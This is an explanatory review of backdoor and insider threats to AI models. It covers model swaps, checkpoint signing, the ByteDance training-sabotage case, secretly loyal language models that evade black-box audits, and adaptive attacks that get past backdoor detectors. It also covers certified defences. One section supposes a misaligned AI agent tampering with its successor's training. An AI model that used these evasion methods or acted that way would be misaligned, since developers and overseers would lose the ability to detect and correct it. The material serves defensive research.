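In a model swap, the attacker trains a poisoned model separately and replaces the legitimate weights with it. Banerjee and Aarne are more concerned about this than about pruning or noising. The replacement can perform as well as the original because the attacker has trained it properly. The attacker needs a suitable model to start from, enough computing power to poison it, and write access to the storage or servers that hold the legitimate weights. An administrator is much more likely than a data contractor to have that access.

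Banerjee and Aarne consider signing checkpoints the most promising defence. After training, the developer hashes the weights and signs the hash with a secret key. Before loading the model, a server recomputes the hash and checks it against the signed one. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend verifying the model's origin at every stage of development and repeating the hash check periodically while the model is in use.

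During training, there is no fixed hash to check against. The developer could save the weights after every update, along with the data, gradients and random seeds, but Banerjee and Aarne expect this to take too much storage. For example, a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes, so saving it after each of 100,000 updates would require 20 million gigabytes for the weights alone.

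A signature also can't show that the model was harmless when the developer signed it. If an engineer has already planted a backdoor through the data or code, the backdoored model gets a genuine signature and passes every later signature check.

### Training code is missing from the ranking

Banerjee and Aarne describe attacks on training infrastructure as bugs or inefficiencies that slow a developer down. They consider these attacks plausible but leave them out of scope. Their description omits attacks that alter the training code to plant a backdoor, which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov demonstrated in 2020. An engineer could carry out such an attack without changing the stored data or editing the finished weights.

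Their advice on securing infrastructure has the same gap, since it focuses on protecting the weights, the training data and the data filters, and does not list the training code separately. A developer who protected only those three could sign a backdoored checkpoint despite having a complete record of clean data.

It is reasonable to rank data poisoning highly because more people can contribute data than can change training code, and developers normally keep a history of code changes. Researchers have also tested data poisoning on much larger models than Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used for their code attack. These reasons support putting data first when ranking attacks by how many people could attempt them, but they don't show that a training engineer, who can change both data and code, would choose the data.

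### How likely each attacker is

Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states the most likely attackers, because they have strong motives, large budgets and a record of similar operations against other critical technologies. They rate insiders as moderately likely attackers. They consider terrorist organisations just as likely as insiders to attempt an attack but less likely to succeed, because limited skills would restrict these groups to crude attacks such as poisoning public datasets. Banerjee and Aarne don't count financially motivated criminals among the main threats, because ransomware or stealing a model pays better than corrupting one.

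These ratings are judgements about motive and ability, not estimates from past attacks, and none comes with a probability. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that the first two categories overlap, because an intelligence service can recruit an employee. A threat model for an attack by a recruited employee should start from the employee's access, regardless of who recruited them.

They expect the risk of prosecution to deter some insiders. But as far as they know, no US court has tested whether the main computer-fraud law covers an employee who uses legitimate access to subvert a model.

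### The ByteDance case

An intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, sabotaged model training in 2024, but nobody has reported that the intern planted a backdoor.

ByteDance dismissed the intern that August. The company said in a statement quoted by Futurism, a technology news site, that the intern "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project but did not affect its commercial projects or large models. It called online reports of more than 8,000 affected processors and losses above $10 million greatly exaggerated. The headline of Rogelberg's *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (2024) nevertheless put the damage at $10 million.

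ByteDance sued for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, and a public apology. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that the company accused the intern of tampering with the project in June and July out of dissatisfaction with how the team allocated resources. Huxiu's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), a commentary published on a Chinese business news site, reports that the court found a breach of contract, awarded ByteDance 500,000 yuan and took away the intern's wages. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in October 2026.

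The extent of the interference is in dispute. The intern admits using a program to stall or stop another intern's jobs about five times in roughly ten days, and says this was because that intern was taking other people's computing resources. Five people, including lead authors on the two affected projects, allege that the interference lasted from March to July. According to Huxiu's account of their allegations, the intern changed the optimiser so that training moved in the wrong direction, and doubled the size of its steps while the logs showed normal values. They also say the intern replaced the fixed random seed for the data order with the current time, so that nobody could reproduce the failures.

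These allegations come from one side. They include a "backdoor" on shared storage, meaning remote access to the team's machines. The former colleagues also allege something close to a model swap. They say the image generator the intern gave them to test was an existing open-source model, not the one the project was training. They have published no technical evidence for this claim. If it is true, comparing the test model's hash with those of the project's checkpoints would have exposed the swap.

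Huxiu also explains how an intern could have had so much access. Members of the group could read and write each other's files, which saved them from copying terabytes of data, and researchers routinely modified their training libraries. The company's security team watched for outside intruders and leaks, not for colleagues interfering with each other's experiments. The former colleagues say the intern attended the meetings where they tried to find the fault, and so could follow their progress.

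The team says it discovered the tampering on 30 July, when someone noticed altered library code on one machine. Login records showed that only the machine's owner and the intern had used it. By then, the team had spent months looking for the cause of failed training runs. A successful backdoor would not have caused these failures, so the team would have had much less reason to search.

### Secret loyalties

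A model with a secret loyalty covertly serves a particular person or organisation, called the principal, while appearing to work normally. An ordinary backdoor links a fixed trigger to a fixed behaviour, but a secretly loyal model might respond to a much wider range of situations with whatever answer would help the principal. In the most advanced form that Banerjee and Aarne describe, the model needs no trigger and works out for itself how to advance the principal's interests. They thought the models available at the time could not do this, but that future ones might.

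Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested a more limited form of secret loyalty. Their three models, with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, encouraged users to take extreme actions that would help a particular politician, but only when a conversation met a certain condition. All three showed this behaviour in about 70% of test conversations that met the condition, at most 2.5% of similar conversations that did not, and at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

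In their black-box audits, Lamerton and Roger tried five methods that use prepared prompts, such as asking the model directly about its loyalties or writing the start of its answer. The table gives the results for the three models.

| What the auditor knew | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| Also the condition that activates this loyalty | 0% |
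| Also the principal, but not the condition | 0% to 17%, depending on the model and method |

Each rate comes from 30 answers, so 17% means five detections. A true detection rate of nearly 10% could still produce no detections in 30 independent answers, but every method failed on every model until the auditor knew the principal.

Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, a program that holds conversations with a model to look for bad behaviour. It could not reliably distinguish the loyal models from ordinary ones unless they gave it both the principal and the condition. With that information, it drew out the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations. But the smallest ordinary model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations, so even these results need to be compared with a clean model's.

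Detection rates were low partly because the loyal models' behaviour did not activate reliably in the unfamiliar conversations that Petri created, which sometimes left nothing to detect. Lamerton and Roger expect that a well-resourced attacker could make the behaviour more reliable. Greater reliability would make it more useful to the attacker but might also give an auditor more chances to see it.

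An auditor who knows neither the principal nor the condition could test many combinations of the two. With 100 possible principals, 100 possible conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, the audit would take 200,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger suggest prioritising the most plausible combinations. They did not test methods that inspect a model's internals, but they note that such methods have found other backdoors.

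Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had a language model rate 100 randomly chosen training conversations for signs of poisoning. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. At 6.25%, three of the five with the highest rating were poisoned, and at about 3%, one of three was. They argue that even one correct flag could start an investigation.

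A random sample of 100 would contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned conversations at these three rates, so probably between a third and a half of them received the highest rating. All three rates are high, and at 0.1% a sample of 100 would have less than a 10% chance of containing any poison. A secret loyalty may need more poison than that, since Lamerton and Roger found that training one in took far more examples than a backdoor with a fixed phrase. The check also works only if the attacker doesn't choose the sample or control the results, and some insiders might do both.

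### AI agents with an employee's access

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne note that Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, reported that AI wrote all of the code he contributed in December 2025. An agent that can write training code has some of a training engineer's access. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a misaligned agent, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, might tamper with the training of its successor. An agent that someone had backdoored could do the same without having goals of its own. An outsider who supplied such an agent could reach the training code without recruiting anyone at the developer.

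Existing safeguards may not cover these agents. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) define an insider by authorised access and potentially harmful actions, whether intentional or not, and argue that AI models can meet both conditions. They found that most insider-risk rules at US government agencies refer to "a person" or "personnel". They recommend testing models in the settings where they will work, monitoring them continuously and limiting the harm they can do. If a developer uses the same model to write and review a code change, one backdoor could affect both steps.

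### Safeguards and the people who run them

Different safeguards limit different insiders, and each depends on someone to operate it.

| Safeguard | Whom it mainly limits | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Data provenance: records of where each example came from and how it changed | Data contractors | Someone falsifies the records, or plants the backdoor through code |
| Separated duties: a second person approves changes | Training engineers | Two people cooperate, an administrator bypasses the approval system, or an executive waives it |
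| Tamper-resistant logs | Engineers and administrators | One administrator controls the log and every copy |
| Signed checkpoints | Administrators | The attacker has the signing key, or plants the backdoor before signing |

Provenance records let a developer trace a suspicious example to a contractor and then check that person's other work. Banerjee and Aarne recommend scrutinizing data from outside firms especially closely.

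Banerjee and Aarne recommend separating duties by having several people authorise changes to datasets, updates to filters and the release of a model. Requiring the same for changes to training code would close the gap in their list. Each approver also has to understand the change and be free to refuse it. Approval from a junior employee who signs whatever an executive asks for adds little protection.

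They also suggest dividing work on the data filters between teams, so that no ordinary insider knows how to get past every filter. This could slow the work and would concentrate knowledge in the few people who oversee the whole system. They also propose planting known-bad examples to check that the filters catch them. An insider who knew which examples were tests could weaken a filter in a way that still caught those examples.

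A tamper-resistant log can link its entries with hashes:

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, eₜ)

where eₜ is the new entry, H the hash function and hₜ₋₁ the hash from the previous step. Changing an old entry changes every hash after it. But an administrator who controls the whole log can change the entry and then recompute all the later hashes. To prevent this, someone outside the administrator's control has to keep a copy of a recent hash. Storage that nobody can overwrite also helps, as long as the administrator can't replace the storage itself or stop new entries from reaching it.

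Signing keys need the same separation. An administrator who both stores the model and has the key can swap the weights and sign the replacement. The developer can give the key to a different team or require two people to sign. Neither arrangement protects against an executive who can order both teams to make an exception.

Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a government could buy models from several developers and use them to check each other's work. This safeguard could help even if an executive at one developer had subverted its model, provided that the other models didn't share the backdoor.

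## How an adaptive attack works and what it does to a defence's results

A supplier who tests a model against published detectors, or an employee who knows which detectors colleagues will run, can design a backdoor to evade them. To test a defence against such people, researchers have to run an adaptive attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) say in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that the attacker should build this attack only after the defenders have completely specified the defence. If the defenders later change the defence, they need a new adaptive attack that accounts for the change.

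Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences against adversarial examples, not backdoors. The defences came from a 2018 machine-learning conference, and their designers had argued that they would withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Athalye and colleagues broke six completely and one partially while staying within each paper's threat model. The designers of one defence had called a stronger attack computationally impossible and reported that their own best attack left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy, which Athalye and colleagues reduced to zero.

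A failed adaptive attack can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Another method, a measure for detecting adversarial examples, had withstood its designers' own adaptive attack, but Athalye and colleagues found that the attack's search had got stuck. Adversarial examples that the original classifier misclassified with high confidence got past the measure, even when the attacker did not know it existed.

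### The worst case and the average

Let S(a, D) be the attack success rate of attack a against defence D. A typical evaluation runs n known attacks and may report their average:

(1/n) Σᵢ S(aᵢ, D)

But a real attacker would choose the attack that works best. If A is the set of all attacks that the threat model allows, the worst case for the defender is

max S(a, D), over every a in A

The success rate of the best attack against a defence D is at least as high as the highest result on the list of attacks used to test D, which is at least as high as the average. The gap can be large because the best attack depends on D, and the list may predate D. The average also depends on which attacks are on the list, so adding ten weak ones lowers it without making the defence any stronger.

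Nobody can run every attack in A, so testing can only show that the worst case is at least as bad as the result of the best attack found so far. One successful attack shows that a defence fails, but a better attack may exist however many have been tried without success. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* reports that no single strategy would have worked against all the defences it covers, and concludes that researchers have to tune each attack to the defence, so a standard set of adaptive attacks would not solve this problem.

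Athalye and colleagues suggest running many attacks and counting the best result for each input. Suppose two attacks each fool a model on a different half of the test images. Each scores 50%, but an attacker who picks the right one for each image scores 100%. Counting this way makes sense for adversarial examples, which the attacker makes one at a time. A backdoor attacker has to choose the attack before training ends, so comparing the attacks' overall success rates is usually fairer for backdoors.

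### The assumption behind each defence

An adaptive attacker tries to beat a defence by finding the assumptions it relies on. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that every backdoor defence must rely on some assumption about how poisoned examples differ from clean ones. Without such an assumption, a trigger is just another feature of the data.

Researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats in the ImageNet training set and left the labels correct. The trained model then tended to label other photographs "cat" when someone added a hat. Some features work as triggers even when nobody has tampered with the training data. For example, an ordinary ImageNet classifier will often label a picture "tennis ball" if someone adds a small tennis ball to it. Without assumptions about natural photographs, a filter has no basis for removing the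 planted hats and keeping the tennis balls.

Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by what they assume:

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples form separate groups inside the model | The attacker makes the groups overlap |
| The trigger has a certain size or shape | The attacker uses a different kind of trigger, such as a hat |
| Poisoned examples don't improve accuracy on clean data | The attacker uses clean-label poisoning |
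| Features shared by many examples are enough for good accuracy | Accuracy on real data often depends on rare features too |

Their own defence assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature's strength as

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

where g(k) is the model's average output on examples with the feature when k training examples contain it. A strong feature is therefore one for which a single extra training example changes the output a lot. If a natural feature were stronger than the trigger, they argue, it would itself make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to flag the planted one first.

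The defence worked well against standard attacks. In eight tests, the backdoored models correctly labelled between 11% and 76% of triggered images. After Khaddaj and colleagues removed the examples their method flagged and retrained, the new models correctly labelled between 83% and 85%. The method requires a lot of computation, since they trained 100,000 models on random parts of the data for each test.

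In one test, Khaddaj and colleagues' assumption failed at first. Attackers had poisoned 5% of the data, and a random half of the dataset already contained so many triggered examples that one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. The researchers solved this by training on smaller parts of the data. An attacker who knew the size of those parts might be able to cause the same failure on purpose, although a defender could respond by trying several sizes.

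### Adapting with poisoned data alone

The first assumption in the table has been tested most directly. Before a network labels a picture, it turns the picture into a list of numbers called its latent representation. In the yellow square example, the model recognises real trucks by features such as wheels and cabs, but the poisoned "trucks" by the square, so the two groups tend to have different representations. Several defences train a model on the suspect data, look for a separate group within each class, delete that group and train again.

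Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, asked whether an attacker who controls only data can prevent this separation. In their attacks, some training pictures with the trigger keep their correct labels, so the model has to combine the trigger with the rest of the picture. This makes the backdoor weaker, so the attacker also uses faint and varied versions of the trigger in the training data and a stronger version when attacking the trained model.

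Qi and colleagues built two attacks on this principle and compared them with six ordinary ones on CIFAR-10. Each attack used 150 poisoned pictures to plant the backdoor, 0.3% of the 50,000 training images. Both adaptive attacks mislabelled these pictures, but one of the ordinary attacks was clean-label. The adaptive attacks also added correctly labelled pictures with the trigger, which the removal rates below exclude. The table gives the range for the six ordinary attacks and the result for each adaptive one.

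| Defence | Poison removed: ordinary | Poison removed: adaptive | Attack success after retraining: ordinary | Attack success after retraining: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 53.8% to 98.0% | 13.3%, 10.0% | 1.1% to 96.4% | 62.0%, 93.1% |
| Activation Clustering | 0% to 100% | 0%, 0% | 1.1% to 95.3% | 76.0%, 97.5% |
| SCAn | 0% to 100% | 0%, 0% | 0.5% to 87.8% | 78.2%, 97.5% |
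| SPECTRE | 96.4% to 100% | 6.9%, 0% | 0.8% to 7.7% | 69.0%, 94.8% |

SPECTRE gives the clearest comparison, because the other three defences already missed some of the ordinary attacks. After SPECTRE was applied, the six ordinary attacks had an average success rate of 3.1%. Adding the two adaptive attacks raises the average to 22.8%, which is still far below the 94.8% success rate of one of them.

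Adapting weakened one of the attacks: without any defence, it succeeded 76.5% of the time, compared with 89.0% for the ordinary attack it was based on. The other succeeded 97.5% of the time without a defence, so SPECTRE barely affected it.

SPECTRE looks much better when it is tested against only one of the two parts of Qi and colleagues' adaptive attack. After the defence, the attack succeeded 32.5% of the time when they used only the correctly labelled pictures, and 9.1% of the time when they used only the varied triggers. Someone who tested only the varied triggers might have concluded that SPECTRE withstands adaptive attacks.

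The attacks became much easier to detect when the number of mislabelled pictures rose to 1,000, because the model then learned a strong signal for the trigger anyway. Some difference between the groups remained even with fewer mislabelled pictures. Qi and colleagues could see it when they used their knowledge of which pictures were poisoned, which a defender doesn't have. They leave open whether poisoned data alone can remove the difference completely.

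Some defences survive the adaptive attacks their designers try. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) relies on the observation that models learn poisoned examples faster than clean ones. The attacker in its tests knows the model's architecture and has all the clean data, but can't interfere with training. One of the adaptive attacks tested makes the model learn the poisoned examples more slowly. This attack succeeded 99.99% of the time without the defence and 0% with it.

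That is better evidence than a test against ordinary attacks, but it shows only that this attack failed. The attack also left the undefended model with 88.23% clean accuracy, compared with 94.49% for the defended one. A developer who knew what accuracy to expect might have noticed the low accuracy, so a more careful attacker would probably want a different attack.

A defence's result can also depend on whether the attacker knows one secret. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) proposes a defence for language models with a backdoor that switches off their refusals. The defence checks whether a user's input changes the model's normal refusal of a harmful request, called the probe. An attacker who knows the probe can train the model to keep refusing it when the trigger is present. The detector scored 42% against this attack and 99.69% against another adaptive attack, on a scale where 50% is guessing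 and 100% is perfect.

The paper calls the first attack unrealistic because the defender can keep the probe secret and change it at random. This argument is reasonable if the defender chooses a new probe after the attacker has committed to the training data, but it doesn't apply to someone who installs the defence with its published probe. Secrecy also gives less protection if the attacker can guess most of the likely probes and train the model to refuse all of them.

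### Adapting with control of training

An attacker who controls training doesn't have to hope that well-chosen examples will produce the right representations. They can train the model to produce them, with an extra term in the loss like the evasion term in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attack. Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, did this by training a second network alongside the model. The second network, called the discriminator, tries to tell from a picture's representation whether the picture contains the trigger. The model's objective is

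L(f(x), y) − λ L_D

where L is the ordinary loss on clean and poisoned examples, L_D is the discriminator's loss, and λ sets how much the second term counts. Because of the minus sign, the model does better when the discriminator does worse. As the two train against each other, the representations of clean and triggered pictures become more alike.

Tan and Shokri tested this on two datasets, CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs, with two kinds of network. The trigger was a small white square on 5% of the training pictures. With an ordinary backdoored model, Spectral Signatures left at most 2.4% of the poison in the dataset, and the trigger worked at most 1.5% of the time after retraining. With the specially trained models, 46.9% to 68.5% of the poison remained, and the trigger worked 89.9% to 97.3% of the time after retraining.

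Activation Clustering did almost as badly. Attack success after retraining rose from at most 1.9% to between 74.3% and 96.2%, even though Tan and Shokri assumed that the defender would always delete the more heavily poisoned of the two groups it found.

An attacker who controls training seems able to hide many more mislabelled pictures than one who controls only the data, as in Qi and colleagues' attacks. Tan and Shokri's CIFAR-10 dataset contained 2,241 mislabelled pictures, over twice the number at which Qi and colleagues' attacks became much easier to detect. This comparison is only approximate because the two papers used different networks.

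Tan and Shokri also tested pruning, which removes the parts of a network that respond most strongly to the trigger. On the traffic signs, pruning removed an ordinary backdoor from one network and lowered its accuracy by about eight points. It failed when they had trained the backdoor to survive pruning. Their general method was less effective against pruning. On CIFAR-10, pruning could still remove the backdoor trained with that method, but only by cutting accuracy to 20%, where guessing would give 10%. They excluded two of their four settings from the comparison because pruning had failed against ordinary backdoors there.

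The data filters failed in these tests because the defender used the attacker's model to inspect the dataset. The filters had successfully cleaned the same dataset when the defender used an ordinary backdoored model. A developer who has the data and trustworthy training code could therefore train a fresh model, use its representations to filter the data, and expect the filters to work as well as they did before. Someone who receives only the finished model can't do this, and neither can a developer whose training library contains the extra loss term.

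A defender can also look for anomalies without examining representations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a detector that makes many slightly changed copies of a model's weights and records how the loss on each input varies between them. If an input's loss rises and falls with the loss on a small set of trusted examples, the model is probably using the same internal mechanism for both. The detector flags inputs whose loss doesn't follow this pattern.

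Keenan and colleagues tested the method on language models trained to hide their backdoors from detectors based on representations. Those detectors failed, while the new one scored at least 0.98 across the types of backdoor, where 1 is perfect. This is a good result, but the test was non-adaptive because the models were trained to evade a different kind of detector.

An adaptive attacker could also target an assumption behind the new detector. Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor has to use combinations of weights that hardly affect normal answers, because otherwise clean accuracy would fall and a routine test would reveal the problem. To violate this assumption, the attacker would have to make the backdoor share more of the model's normal mechanisms without lowering clean accuracy. Their argument suggests that this is difficult but doesn't prove that it is impossible.

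### The timing of the attack

Research on jailbreaks and prompt injection shows how much quick feedback helps an attacker. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against these attacks. Their automated methods generate an input, score the model's response, keep what works and try again. The researchers also ran a competition in which more than 500 people looked for successful attacks by hand.

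Adaptive attacks got past most of the defences tested more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. For example, two defences that change how the prompt presents untrusted text let through as few as 1% of the attacks in a standard test set, but both let through over 95% when the attack was adapted to them.

One experiment separates the effect of searching from the effect of knowing the defence. The defence, MELON, runs the model a second time with a different task and checks whether it makes the same tool calls. A search without knowledge of MELON succeeded 76% of the time. When Nasr and colleagues gave the search MELON's paper and code, success rose to 95%. Much of the attacker's advantage therefore came from being able to keep trying.

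The attackers in these results worked on finished models and could change their inputs after every response, so the results aren't evidence about backdoors. A contributor to a public dataset usually gets only one delayed attempt at each model. They can come closest to Nasr and colleagues' method by running their own copy of the defence on a substitute model and changing the poison until it gets through.

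Testing an attack on a substitute model helps the attacker only to the extent that the substitute resembles the developer's model. Shumailov and colleagues' data-ordering attack, for example, worked much less well when the attacker had to use a substitute.

The order of moves affects the worst case. If the attacker chooses after seeing the defence, the best the defender can achieve is

min over D of max over a of S(a, D)

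If the defender chooses after seeing the attack, the best the attacker can achieve is

max over a of min over D of S(a, D)

The second value is never higher than the first, so a defender never does worse by moving second. A developer who collects data from the web moves second, but usually without knowing which attack the data contains, and so gets only part of the benefit. A developer who uses a well-known defence unchanged may get no benefit, because the contributor could have tested the poison against that defence before publishing the data.

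*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) studies this asymmetry in a case where the people poisoning the data want privacy. Tools such as Fawkes, which has over 500,000 downloads, alter people's photographs so that face-recognition systems trained on them will fail. Users publish the altered photographs once, and those photographs then have to fool every later model. The paper found that a company could train a model to resist the alterations, or wait for better technology.

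A backdoor attacker faces the same delay but has an easier goal. The attacker may be satisfied if the poison works on one widely used model, whereas someone who wants privacy needs it to work on every face-recognition model that uses their photographs.

### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a proof that limits what any attack within a stated budget can do, including unknown attacks, so evaluating it doesn't require a search for the strongest attack. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proposed a well-known defence of this kind against poisoned data. The method divides the training set into k parts, trains a separate classifier on each part, and takes a vote among the classifiers for every input.

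A hash function assigns each example to a part using only the example itself. Adding or removing one example therefore changes only one part, and at most one vote. Altering an example counts as two changes because it removes the old version and adds a new one, which may land in a different part.

If the winning class c has n_c votes, its prediction is safe against up to

⌊(n_c − max(n_c′ + t)) / 2⌋

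changes to the training set. The maximum covers every other class c′, and t is 1 if c′ would win a tie against c and 0 otherwise. The brackets mean rounding down. The division by two reflects the fact that a single changed vote can take one from the winner and give it to the runner-up.

Suppose 50 classifiers vote on a photograph, with 30 votes for "truck", 12 for "car" and 8 for "dog". Ties go to the class that comes first in the alphabet, so "truck" would lose a tie. The certificate is (30 − 13) / 2 = 8.5, rounded down to 8, where 13 is the 12 votes for "car" plus one because "car" would win a tie. After eight changes, "truck" still wins by at least 22 votes to 20. After nine, the vote could be 21 each, and "car" would win. An attacker can use up eight changes by adding eight pictures or altering four.

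The attacker may know all of this, including which part each poisoned picture will go to. In Levine and Feizi's experiments the hash is the sum of the picture's pixel values, which an attacker could easily adjust. Choosing where the poisoned pictures go does not affect the certificate, because the proof already assumes that every change flips a vote in the most harmful way.

The certificate also covers pictures with a trigger. A developer who suspects poison can count the actual votes on such a picture. If the number of poisoned changes is within the certificate, training on the clean data would have given the same answer, but that answer could still be wrong. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the protection against backdoors assumes the trigger wouldn't already work on a model trained without poison, and the tennis ball would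 break this assumption.

The certificates' main weakness is that they cover few changes on difficult tasks. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results for handwritten digits (MNIST) and CIFAR-10. The last column gives the number of changes at which half of the test images are still correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Training examples | Parts | Clean accuracy | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
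| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 44.52% | Fewer than half certified |

More parts allow larger certificates in principle, since a certificate can't exceed half the number of parts. But each classifier learns from less data and makes more mistakes. With 50 parts, each CIFAR-10 classifier is trained on about 1,000 pictures, and its accuracy by itself is only 56.39%.

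Nine changes are 0.018% of the CIFAR-10 training set. The attacker in the yellow square example altered 500 pictures, which counts as 1,000 changes. Even the smaller of Qi and colleagues' two adaptive attacks made 300 changes by mislabelling 150 pictures, not counting the pictures it altered but labelled correctly. The certificates don't cover attacks this large. Voting might still stop some of them, but finding out would again require testing.

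Khaddaj and colleagues use the last assumption in their table to explain these small certificates. If the model needs rare features for good accuracy, splitting the data leaves most classifiers without them. But this defence fails more visibly than the others. If the assumption is false, the developer sees low accuracy or small certificates, whereas SPECTRE gave no warning that it had missed nearly all the poison.

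A better method may not produce much larger certificates. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on how much poison any defence can withstand. If the conjecture is true, partition-and-vote comes within a constant factor of that limit, provided its classifiers learn from the data as efficiently as possible. Larger certificates would then come from finding classifiers that need fewer examples.

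Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, extended the method to language models. A language model generates its answer token by token, so changing one token can change everything after it. Many changes are harmless, such as starting an answer with "To" instead of "You". Ghitu and Wicker therefore certify two properties. Stability means the attacker can't change the output at all, and validity means the attacker can't produce a particular harmful output.

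Validity is often easier to guarantee. In the vote on the truck, nine changes could turn the answer into "car". If no classifier voted for "ship", the attacker would have to move 15 votes from "truck" to "ship" to win on a tie. Ghitu and Wicker certified that an agent's tool calls stay valid when an attacker changes up to 0.5% of the dataset. In tests with actual backdoor attacks, the voting also reduced the attacks' success rate from between 40% and 48% to below 6%. The method is slow because it runs many models for each answer, and they describe this slowness as an open problem.

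### Why the guarantee needs honest training code

Ghitu and Wicker's attacker knows the architecture, the dataset, the training order and the settings, but can change only the data. Levine and Feizi's theorem has the same restriction, since it holds for a fixed training procedure and hash function. The theorem bounds how many votes an attacker can change, because each poisoned example reaches only one classifier.

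Altered training code reaches all 50 classifiers. Suppose the developer trains them with a library whose loss contains a hidden backdoor term. If the backdoor works in every classifier, all 50 will give the attacker's label when the trigger appears. The formula then gives a certificate of 24 or 25, depending on the tie rule, which is the highest possible with 50 classifiers. The certificate would be correct, since no small change to the data would alter the answer, but it would be certifying the attacker's label.

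A shared starting model causes the same problem. Developers usually fine-tune a pre-trained language model, so classifiers that start from the same model share its pre-training even if each is fine-tuned on a different part of the data. If the pre-trained model already has a backdoor that survives fine-tuning, every classifier may inherit it.

The voting argument could in principle also apply to code. If a developer used five independently written programs to train ten classifiers each, one compromised program could change at most ten votes, so a prediction with a lead of more than 20 would not change. The programs could not share any components, because a compromised shared component could change all 50 votes.

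## What defence papers assume, and how many test an adaptive attacker

Most backdoor defences have no certificate, so the evidence for them comes from experiments in which the defence's designers chose the attacks. Abad and colleagues read 183 defence papers from 2018 to 2025 to find out what these experiments cover. All but two of the papers come from nine leading conferences, four on security and five on AI.

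About 58% of the papers, or roughly 106, consider an adaptive attacker. The share was about 67% at the security conferences and 55% at the AI conferences. Only about 48 of the papers come from security conferences, so this difference amounts to about six papers.

Abad and colleagues write in their introduction that defences are "almost never tested against adaptive attackers", but their own count of 58% contradicts this. They may have meant that many of the tests are weak. The 58% includes weak and strong tests alike, so it is best read as an upper limit on the share of papers with a serious adaptive test.

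Nearly 60% of the defences act after training and 33% during it, while fewer than 5% act before it. Someone who downloads a finished model can therefore use the most common kind of defence. Adaptive tests also matter most for this kind, because a supplier can test against published detectors. Abad and colleagues don't say how many of the adaptive tests were for defences at each stage, but anyone could work this out from the data published with their survey.

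The non-adaptive tests are often narrow too. A typical paper uses three datasets and one to five attacks. The two most common attacks, BadNets and Blended, date from 2017, and the other three in the top five date from 2021 or earlier. Fewer than half of the papers report clean accuracy, without which a reader can't tell whether a defence removed the backdoor or ruined the model.

### Abad and colleagues' own experiments

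Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments on 16 defences. They describe some of these as tests against "adaptive, stealthy attacks", but they used five published attacks and did not tailor any of them to a defence. The experiments show how well the defences work outside the conditions their designers chose, but not what an attacker who knew the defence could do.

Many of the defences failed even these tests. NAD, which repairs a finished model, kept clean accuracy above 60% on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and held average attack success to between 20% and 33%. On ImageNet it reduced clean accuracy to 0.1%. Metasift, which looks for a clean subset of the training data, did better on ImageNet, where it kept accuracy near 71% and attack success below 2%. On CIFAR-100 its accuracy was about 12%, and attack success reached 68% at the highest poison rate. Abad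 and colleagues used each defence's default settings, which they accept probably made several defences look worse than they are.

Metasift's good result on ImageNet also covers fewer attacks than it seems to, because two of the five, including the only clean-label one, succeeded less than 2% of the time there without any defence.

The experiments also mix threat models. Abad and colleagues say they follow no single one because each defence makes its own assumptions. They ran all five attacks as data poisoning at fixed rates, which fairly tests a defence against a contributor to a dataset. A detector for downloaded models should also be tested against a supplier who controls the training, but these experiments include no such attacker.

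### Excluding the adaptive attacker

Some papers explicitly exclude adaptive attackers. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina et al., 2026) describes a detector that a public hub could use to screen uploaded LoRA adapters without running them. Its threat model assumes that the attacker supplies the adapter but does not adapt to the detector.

The detector examines the adapter's changes to four weight matrices in one layer of the model. For each matrix it computes five statistics, most of them based on singular values, which measure how strongly the change acts in each of its independent directions. One statistic is the share of the largest singular value:

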